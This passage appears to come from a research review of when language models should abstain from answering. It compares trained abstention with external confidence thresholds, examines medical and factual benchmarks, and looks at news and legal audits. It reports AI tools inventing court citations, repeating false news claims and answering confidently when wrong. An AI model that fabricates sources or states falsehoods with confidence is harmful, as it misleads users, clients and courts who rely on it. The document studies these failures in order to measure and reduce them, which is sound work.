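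The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model abstains. Before abstention training, Che and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model answered 91% of the questions it was able to answer, and offering it the option to abstain reduced this to 51%. Training doesn't remove this sensitivity, since Moon's trained models became far less cautious when asked to be brief. A developer should therefore test a trained model with the final prompt, on question formats that were not in the training data.

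### Trained abstention against an external threshold

Zhang and colleagues compared trained abstention with external thresholds on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, without a search tool. They trained models to abstain with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, which recalculates the credit for abstaining as training proceeds. They also trained the same starting models on the same questions for accuracy alone, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. TAPS is their name for accuracy training followed by an external threshold.

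They matched coverage by releasing as many of the highest-scoring answers as the abstention-trained model had given. The table shows the average share of released answers that were wrong, with a probe as the confidence score:

| Abstention training | Trained to abstain | Original model with threshold | Accuracy-trained model with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, a = 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
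| TruthRL, a = 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, a = −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS had the lowest average error in every row. Its average error was only 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it had the lower error in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on which TAPS's error rate was 5.1 points lower. On the other two models, TAPS's error rate was 0.3 points higher on average.

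The stronger argument for TAPS is that the operator can adjust its coverage by moving the cut-off. The rewards for the three TruthRL versions imply thresholds of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, but the versions' coverage differed by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

Accuracy training made some of Llama's own confidence signals worse, including semantic entropy. The probe held up better because the researchers refitted it after training.

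None of these systems is accurate enough for high-stakes questions. With 26% of answers wrong, answering is worthwhile only if L is below about 2.8.

### Why trained models won at high penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues reached a different result in mathematics. They trained a model to state its confidence, rewarding both correctness and calibration, and released its answers when the confidence reached L/(1 + L). They compared it with the models trained for each penalty. The first two columns of results show the share answered and, in brackets, the share of answers that were wrong:

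| L | Threshold on stated confidence | Trained for that penalty | Trained model's advantage, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% (11.3%) | 100% (11.4%) | −0.3 |
| 1 | 95% (7.8%) | 94% (6.7%) | 1.5 |
| 2 | 87% (6.7%) | 92% (6.6%) | 4.4 |
| 5 | 87% (6.7%) | 87% (6.0%) | 4.0 |
| 10 | 45% (5.7%) | 66% (4.2%) | 18.6 |

Differences in coverage don't explain the trained models' advantage. At L = 1 and L = 5, the two methods answered almost the same share of questions, and the trained models made fewer errors. At L = 10, the trained model answered more questions and was also more accurate.

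A poor confidence score is probably one reason these results conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues. Raising the cut-off on stated confidence from 0.67 to 0.83 changed almost nothing, while raising it to 0.91 withheld another 41% of all answers. At L = 10, the 0.83 cut-off would have earned 22.9 points per 100 questions instead of 16.7. About a third of the trained model's advantage therefore came from a badly placed cut-off, which recalibration might have corrected. The rest probably arose because stated confidence ranked the answers poorly. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect with average token probability, a weak score. Only 59% of the answers they withheld using it were wrong, compared with 84% of TruthRL's abstentions.

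The training algorithm may matter as well. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a heavier penalty could have a larger effect. That could explain why their penalties changed coverage so much while TruthRL's rewards hardly did.

The tasks also differ. A model working on a mathematics problem can notice that its solution has reached a contradiction, and training can teach it when to give up, but a model that misremembers a fact has no such sign of its error. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could train models at L = 10 and compare them with an accuracy-trained model and a probe on the same factual questions, at matched coverage.

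### Choosing between training and a threshold

For factual questions, it is better to start by training the model for accuracy and keeping the abstention threshold outside it. The operator can then change L for different users and recalibrate when the documents change. If the error rate is too high to certify, the operator can raise the threshold, whereas a model trained to abstain might need retraining.

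Training a model to abstain makes more sense when the decision depends on something an ordinary confidence score doesn't measure, such as whether the retrieved passages contain enough evidence. It may also suit long reasoning tasks with a fixed penalty and reliable automatic grading. The developer should avoid dividing rewards by their standard deviation and monitor coverage on questions the model is known to answer correctly.

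Combining the two methods works only if training leaves coverage high, because a threshold can withhold answers but can't recover ones the model never gave. A moderate training penalty followed by a strict external threshold is therefore more promising than a severe training penalty. Zhang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL on Qwen3-8B. At low coverage, where a cautious service would operate, the combination matched and sometimes beat TAPS on two datasets and did about as well on the third.

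The software around the model must also preserve its abstentions. Mohamadi and colleagues tested a system that passed each declined mathematics problem to successively less cautious models until one answered. Compared with the L = 10 model alone, this raised correct answers from 63% to 90% of all problems, but wrong answers rose from 2.8% to 10.0%. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses ten, the average score falls from 0.35 to −0.10. A high-stakes assistant should instead pass the question to a person or look for better evidence.

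## Assistants in use: medicine, law, news and the people who rely on them

An abstention helps a user only if they then find a better answer than the one the assistant withheld. Most benchmarks count the errors that abstention prevents but don't measure what the user does next. Studies of assistants in medicine, law and news come closer to real use, although in most of them researchers choose the questions and nobody acts on the answers.

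### What current models do with facts they don't know

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including health and law. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so L is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. When the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched the test, it reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

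The best models now do far better, even though Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that had become too easy. The leader on the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with a score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy but scored 46. Their published scores imply these results:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
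| Correct | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Abstained or partly answered | 37% | 10% |
| Share of full answers that were wrong | 7% | 24% |
| Answering is worthwhile if L is below | 13 | 3.1 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Gemini is the better choice when L is above about 0.5. At L = 9, Gemini would score about 18 points per 100 questions, while Fable would lose 130. An external threshold might close much of this gap, depending on how well Fable's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones.

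Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so it is neither the selective risk nor the joint error rate. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30, its hallucination rate is 25%. If it then learns to answer 20 of those 30 correctly and still gets 10 wrong, the rate doubles to 50%. A very low rate can also come from abstaining on nearly everything. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters.

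Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November 2026. Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2. If Astra answered 68% of the questions correctly, a hallucination rate of 59% would mean it answered 19% of all the questions wrongly.

Some newer models abstain less than their predecessors. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Fable 5 on the earlier version of the test (67.2% against 65.4%), but its share of wrong answers also rose by about 1.8 percentage points, which left its score unchanged. The additional answers were right about half the time, which is acceptable at L = 1 but much too risky for drug doses. Anthropic reports a similar pattern for another of its models, Mythos 5.1, which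 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score was slightly lower.

Safety refusals complicate these comparisons. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5, an older model answered in its place on about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included such substitute answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

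Short factual questions also can't test whether an accurate answer leaves out something important. In one of Artificial Analysis' coding tests, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol because it was more likely to omit key facts. An assistant that gives the right interval between Tylenol doses but omits the daily maximum could cause harm without saying anything false.

### Medical questions with a missing fact

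Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested whether models notice that a medical question lacks necessary information. They used 1,007 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams, and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private question bank. Each question had four versions:

1. The original question.
2. The original question with an added option to abstain.
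3. The question without its most important fact.
4. The question without that fact, but with the option to abstain.

GPT-4.1-mini chose and removed the facts. The answer key stayed the same, so a model could still be marked correct on an altered question by guessing the original answer.

The table shows results on MedQA when models had the option to abstain. They saw no worked examples, and the prompt didn't ask them to reason step by step:

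| Model | Abstained, original | Share of answers correct, original | Abstained, fact missing | Share of answers correct, fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 80% | 0% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 71% | 4% | 55% |
| Phi-4 | 1% | 68% | 3% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13% | 63% | 21% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 62% | 49% | 49% |

Removing the fact made every model in the table much less accurate, but abstention rose by at most 11 percentage points. The four OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, never abstained in any test.

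The set-up may partly explain those zeros. The basic prompt told models to make their "best effort" to choose the correct answer and didn't mention abstaining. The researchers may also have recorded the choices incorrectly. GPT-4.1-nano did little better than chance in some tests, and a model guessing at random would pick the abstain option about once in six questions.

Qwen2.5 7B abstained the most. Adding the option to abstain to the original questions removed 16 of its correct answers and 22 of its wrong answers per 100 questions. If abstaining is worth 0, the option improves its score only when L is above about 0.7.

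Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering an option to abstain increases a model's uncertainty more than removing a fact does. They measured uncertainty by the number of options in a conformal prediction set with 90% coverage. But adding an option also raises the maximum size of the set. In one test, GPT-4o's average set grew from five options to six, which in both cases was every option available. Some of the reported increase in uncertainty therefore comes from having more options.

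Adding an "Unknown" option can also cause abstention that has little to do with doubt. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added this option to several tests. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 78% of one set of logic problems without the option, but abstained on 42% of them with it. On the medical test MedQA, it scored 94% without the option and abstained on only 0.6% of questions with it. An operator therefore can't assume that an option with a large effect on one kind of question will have any effect on medical ones.

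Worked examples seemed to help in the study by Machcha and colleagues. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5 14B abstained on 9% of the original questions and 30% of the altered ones, a gap of 21 points instead of 8. However, the examples for original and altered questions came from different pools. Abstaining was the correct answer to about a quarter of the examples in the pool for altered questions and to none in the pool for original questions. Developers of a deployed assistant couldn't match the pool to each question this way, because they wouldn't know in advance whether a fact was missing.

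Human annotators checking the Qwen models also judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of 49 altered questions. The models abstained on only five of those 38, a recall of 13%. They also abstained on two of the 11 questions that a clinician could have answered, so five of their seven abstentions (71%) were justified. Machcha and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rarely abstain unnecessarily, but abstaining at random would have been justified 78% of the time. Seven abstentions are too few to show whether the models did better or worse than chance.

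These are still exam questions. A doctor who lacked an important fact would ask the patient or order a test, and the models could do neither. The low recall therefore suggests that models overlook missing information, but it is weaker evidence of how often a medical assistant would harm someone.

### Invented citations in court

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, the court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The article isn't a strong source, because its 4.2% figure for Gemini 4 Carbon conflicts with Artificial Analysis' page, which gave 11% for that model and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

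The tracker's count can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI. Some of the increase could come from more lawyers using AI or more judges checking citations. The count also leaves out invented citations that lawyers caught before filing or that courts missed. But it does show that a professional between the assistant and the court doesn't always stop an error.

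The sanctions give a rough idea of L. Suppose a correct answer saves a lawyer an hour worth $300. Dividing $110,000 by the 23 fabrications gives about $4,800 each, which makes L about 16 and the threshold 0.94. If only one fabrication in ten led to such a penalty, L would be 1.6 and the threshold 0.61. Both thresholds are too low for most legal work, since they ignore the harm to the client and to the lawyer's reputation.

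Evaluations of legal research should count wrong answers and incomplete ones separately. A lawyer who reads "no authority found" in a memo can keep looking, but an invented case makes the memo look finished. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of practice. It now gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every grading criterion. This is stricter than ignoring the hallucination, but a tool that would otherwise get no credit still loses nothing by inventing a case, as in the accuracy-only tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised.

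### News assistants that stopped declining

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots with prompts based on false claims that are spreading online. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compared the ten leading tools in August 2024 and August 2025. The last two rows follow from its figures:

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
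| Gave no response | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Responded without repeating it | 51% | 65% |
| Share of responses that repeated it | 26% | 35% |

The share of all prompts that led to a false claim nearly doubled, but the selective risk, the share of responses that were false, rose less, from 26% to 35%, because the tools responded more often. Per 100 prompts, the tools gave 14 more sound responses and 17 more false ones. If a non-response is worth 0, users were better off only if L, the loss from a false response relative to the gain from a sound one, was below about 0.8.

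Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that AI companies had updated their chatbots to decline less often and given them web access. Both changes happened between the two audits, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the increase. A chatbot that stopped declining but still relied on memory might have done better or worse.

The averages combine tools with very different results. The Decoder reports that Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its responses and Gemini in 16.67%. Perplexity had debunked every claim in 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later. The Claude and Gemini figures would correspond to three and five failures in 30 prompts. With so few prompts, Claude's true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

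NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found a rate of more than 28% in January 2026. That audit covered 11 tools and only ten false claims, so the apparent improvement since August 2025 could be due to an easier set of claims.

An older NewsGuard audit shows that a caveat doesn't always stop a chatbot from spreading a falsehood. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* summarises the results of 570 prompts. The chatbots refused 144 times, debunked the claim 245 times and repeated it 181 times, including 29 times with a disclaimer. Counting those 29 responses as correct expressions of uncertainty would make the chatbots look safer than they were, since the user still read the false claim.

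NewsGuard chooses claims that are likely to mislead, so its figures overstate how often chatbots get ordinary news questions wrong. In a broader test, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. The EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of responses. Poor sourcing was the most common, affecting 31% of all responses and 72% of Gemini's.

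A response could state the facts correctly and still have a significant issue, such as attributing them to the wrong broadcaster. The 45% is therefore not a selective risk that an operator could compare with a threshold. For questions about the BBC's own news, the share of responses with significant issues fell from 51% in a BBC study published in February 2025 to 37% in the later one, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

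The EBU and BBC guidance that accompanies the study lists both refusing legitimate news questions and answering them in an over-confident tone as faults. An assistant that only avoided refusals could end up like ChatGPT Search in an older test described in The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). It was the only tool to answer all 200 queries, and it was completely right on 28% and completely wrong on 57%. At those rates, answering everything was worthwhile only if L was below about 0.5.

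### What an abstention costs the user

The comparisons so far give a first estimate of how many correct answers are lost for each error avoided by abstaining. The figure was about 0.7 with Qwen2.5 7B on MedQA, 0.8 in the NewsGuard audits and 1 with Fable 5 compared with Fable 5.1. Only the first comes from the same model answering the same questions. In all three cases, abstaining would be worthwhile in a high-stakes service, provided that users who get no answer are no worse off than before they asked.

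When an assistant abstains, users may turn to a worse source. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test run with NewsGuard, compared chatbots with search engines and found that the chatbots failed less often. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the false narrative at all. A search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information.

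The search engines did worse even though one accurate link was enough for them to pass. A user might still click on a false link, so the comparison may overstate how well search performs. But the test covered only foreign propaganda, and someone looking up a dose of Tylenol could easily find the manufacturer's label.

When users act on whatever they find after the assistant abstains, the accuracy of that source becomes the threshold for answering. Suppose a search leads them to the right answer 80% of the time, and a mistake does the same harm wherever it came from. An assistant that is 85% sure should then answer, even if L is 99, because abstaining would make a mistake more likely. If the user would instead ask a pharmacist who is right 99% of the time, the assistant should abstain. An assistant that abstains can also direct users to a better source by saying "check the directions on the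 box or call a pharmacist" instead of "I don't know," which leaves them to search on their own.

How much users trust the assistant also affects L. In research described by the BBC, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of people under 35, said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. Suppose L is 19 when nobody checks the answers. If half of users check and catch every error, the average L falls to 9.5 and the threshold falls from 0.95 to about 0.90. An operator whose users trust the tool completely should not count on this reduction. Even people who say they distrust an assistant may act on its answer when they are in a hurry.

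None of these audits or surveys recorded what people did after an assistant abstained or expressed doubt. An operator could measure this by taking questions with known answers and randomly giving users a plain answer, an answer with a stated probability, or an abstention with a suggested source. The operator would then record what each user decided, whether the decision was right, and how long it took. For dangerous questions, the test should use hypothetical cases so that nobody acts on a wrong answer. The results would directly measure the value of abstaining and show whether a stated probability makes people check more carefully.

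### The experts who take the deferred questions

Abstaining can also overload the people users turn to instead. Suppose a drug-information service receives 10,000 questions a day and abstains on 40% of them. If one in ten of the users who get no answer calls a pharmacist, and each call takes five minutes, pharmacists spend 33 hours a day on these calls. Raising the threshold until the service abstains on 60% would increase this to 50 hours.

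If the pharmacists have only 40 hours, they can take 480 of the 600 calls. Suppose the other 120 callers search the web, where they find the right answer 80% of the time, while the pharmacists are right 99% of the time. The average accuracy across all 600 callers is then

$$0.8\times0.99+0.2\times0.80=95.2\%$$

For these callers, the threshold should therefore fall from 0.99 to about 0.95. A stricter threshold creates more calls, and once the pharmacists are too busy to take them all, each further abstention does less good. So the operator has to choose the threshold and staffing level together. The needless-abstention penalty in Lei and colleagues' benchmark is meant to represent this kind of shortage.

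Five minutes per call may also be too low. An assistant that abstains on the right questions sends pharmacists the hardest ones, which could take longer than a typical question. Showing them the assistant's draft might save time, but they could accept a wrong draft without checking it, as the sanctioned attorneys apparently did. An operator can test for this by including some drafts with known errors and counting how many the pharmacists correct.
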